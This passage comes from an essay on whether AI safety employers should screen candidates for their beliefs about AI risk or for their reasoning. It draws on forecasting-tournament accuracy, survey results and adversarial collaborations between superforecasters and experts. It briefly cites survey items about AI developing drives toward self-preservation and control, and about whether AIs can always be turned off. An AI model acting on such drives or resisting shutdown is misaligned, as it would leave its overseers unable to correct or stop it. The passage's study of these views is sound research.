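| AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI scores on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI scores on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. But all four outcomes reflect the rapid improvement of large language models, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence.

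The experts may also have done better on AI because of a general habit of expecting big changes in one's own field. They expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but in climate technology their forecasts were less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

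The correlations between near-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If an employer had hired the tournament's most accurate forecasters, their average estimate of AI risk would therefore have been roughly the same as that of participants hired at random. On this evidence, screening for forecasting skill would select largely different people than screening for a belief about AI risk.

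The check could easily have missed a weak relationship. It used only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI. The participants were also all fairly skilled, which makes a correlation harder to find. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

By 2026, superforecasters had moved much closer to AI specialists on how much AI would change the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from that April and May, which asked about AI that would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was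 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The institute also asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the two groups.

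As far as anyone knows, this convergence doesn't extend to views about danger. The 2026 report has no new estimates of extinction risk, but 70% of its superforecasters expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of its experts. These experts were a different group from the tournament's and included economists and industry leaders, who may never have been as worried. The answers also took much less work. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys, compared with the skeptics' 80 hours.

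### Whether doubters just don't know the arguments

Perhaps careful people would agree if they all knew the arguments. Field suspected this because the AI experts in the survey who were more familiar with the arguments tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest.

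However, familiarity explains little of the disagreement in Field's data. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary magazine article about AI. None clearly changed people's views. The reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a month of study would do.

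The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on that point, because the skeptics studied the arguments for weeks and could summarize them well, yet ended with an estimate of 0.12%. Unfamiliarity may explain why many machine learning researchers haven't thought much about AI risk, but it doesn't explain why people who have studied the arguments remain doubtful.

Vocabulary is also a poor guide to what people understand. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most had never heard the term for this idea or knew only the name. Even in their own field, 43% had never heard of "empirical risk minimization", a standard term in machine learning theory, or knew only the name. An employer who wants to know whether a candidate has considered an argument should describe it and ask what they think.

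### Three explanations and what they mean for hiring

**Good reasoning may leave the question open.** The adversarial collaboration supports this explanation best. The two sides understood each other, largely agreed that very capable AI was coming, and could name findings that would change their views. They disagreed about how much weight to give different kinds of argument, and no available evidence settles that.

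If this is right, screening for conclusions turns away good reasoners and gains little, because agreement with the employer reveals little about how well someone thinks. Screening for disposition would produce a staff who disagree about the size of the risk, so the employer would need a way to make decisions without consensus, such as Coefficient Giving's rule that staff voice their concerns and then put full effort behind the decision.

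**Forecasting skill may not carry over to unprecedented events.** Most evidence of the superforecasters' skill comes from political questions that resolved within two years. Forecasters usually do well by assuming slow change, but that assumption could fail badly for an AI catastrophe, which would be the first of its kind. Even on the tournament's short-term questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change.

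On this explanation, the superforecasters' low estimates are weak evidence that the risk is low. But the AI experts have no record of predicting catastrophes either, so an employer would have no better reason to require applicants to share the experts' conclusion. Screening for how people reason would still help with most of the judgments the job requires, such as whether a test result means what it seems to mean, though it couldn't guarantee that the people hired are right about catastrophic risk.

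**One group may have reasoned worse than the other.** *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) points to some signs of this among the most worried participants. These participants made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates of AI risk would be. Karger and colleagues think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them soon.

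Someone would also make extreme long-range forecasts if the danger were real and some decades away. The misjudgment of other people's views is stronger evidence, because the institute could check it. It is a natural mistake for people whose colleagues mostly share their worries, and an employer who screens for conclusions makes it more likely.

The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were good at predicting one another, perhaps only because they had often discussed forecasting together.

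The other side also shows signs of poor reasoning. The superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, and a habit of distrusting arguments with several steps could make people slow to see a new kind of danger. On both sides, people's beliefs may follow their wishes. In Field's survey, those who wanted AGI soon were much more likely to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI than those who never wanted it built. Field's data can't show whether the belief led to the wish or the reverse.

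If an employer knew which group had reasoned worse, it would have a good reason to screen for beliefs about AI risk, since one answer would be a sign of a mistake. Screening for beliefs and screening for reasoning would then select many of the same people. But an AI safety organization whose staff are worried about the risk will tend to think the skeptics made the mistake, and a skeptical organization would think the opposite. Either would need evidence that doesn't depend on its own view of the risk, and so far that evidence is mixed.

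The first two explanations are compatible with each other and fit the results better than the third. The institute found that skilled people disagreed and that their accuracy on other questions had little to do with which side they took. Both findings are to be expected if the question is open and nobody has a record of answering questions like it.

### Whether standing firm shows a closed mind

Coefficient Giving asked applicants for its technical AI safety team to update their views regularly through conversation with others. Most of the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration would have struggled to show that they did this about AI risk, and an interviewer who watched them might have marked down nearly everyone for failing to change their mind.

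People have no reason to change their minds when they hear an argument they have already taken into account. Many of the concerned participants presumably knew the usual doubts before they joined, and the skeptics had heard the case for concern in the tournament. Answers to the cruxes could have given them new evidence, but most of those answers wouldn't be available until 2030. Participants who didn't change their views over the eight weeks may have been waiting for that evidence.

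However, learning that able people disagree is itself some evidence, and the participants seem to have given it very little weight. Even if they had wanted to compromise, they would have had trouble agreeing on a number, because different ways of averaging give very different results. The final medians were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics, and their simple average is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, is about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. Adopting 10% would have multiplied the skeptics' estimate by more than 80, and adopting 1.7% would have cut the concerned group's by more than 90%.

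Scholars who join adversarial collaborations on other subjects often keep their beliefs too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group thought they had learned when each side's theory holds, which an interviewer would miss by listening only for "I was wrong."

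People who are unmoved by debate may still respond to events. The concerned participant who went from 60% to 30% changed their estimate partly because public attitudes to AI risk had changed. After nine months of AI progress, the superforecasters on the 2026 panel raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did. In an hour's conversation, these people look the same as someone who would never change their view.

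Candidates' peers may also influence their views. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because people expect their peers to have a good reason for changing. People may also simply defer to their peers. Either way, someone who works only with people who agree with them is less likely to see a trusted colleague change their mind before they do.

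An interviewer can learn more by asking what would change a candidate's estimate, and by how much, than by arguing to see whether the candidate gives way. The employer could keep the answers of the people it hires and review them when an event they named happens. That would be too late to inform the original hiring decision, but after several rounds the employer would know whether people who gave good answers had changed their estimates as they said they would.
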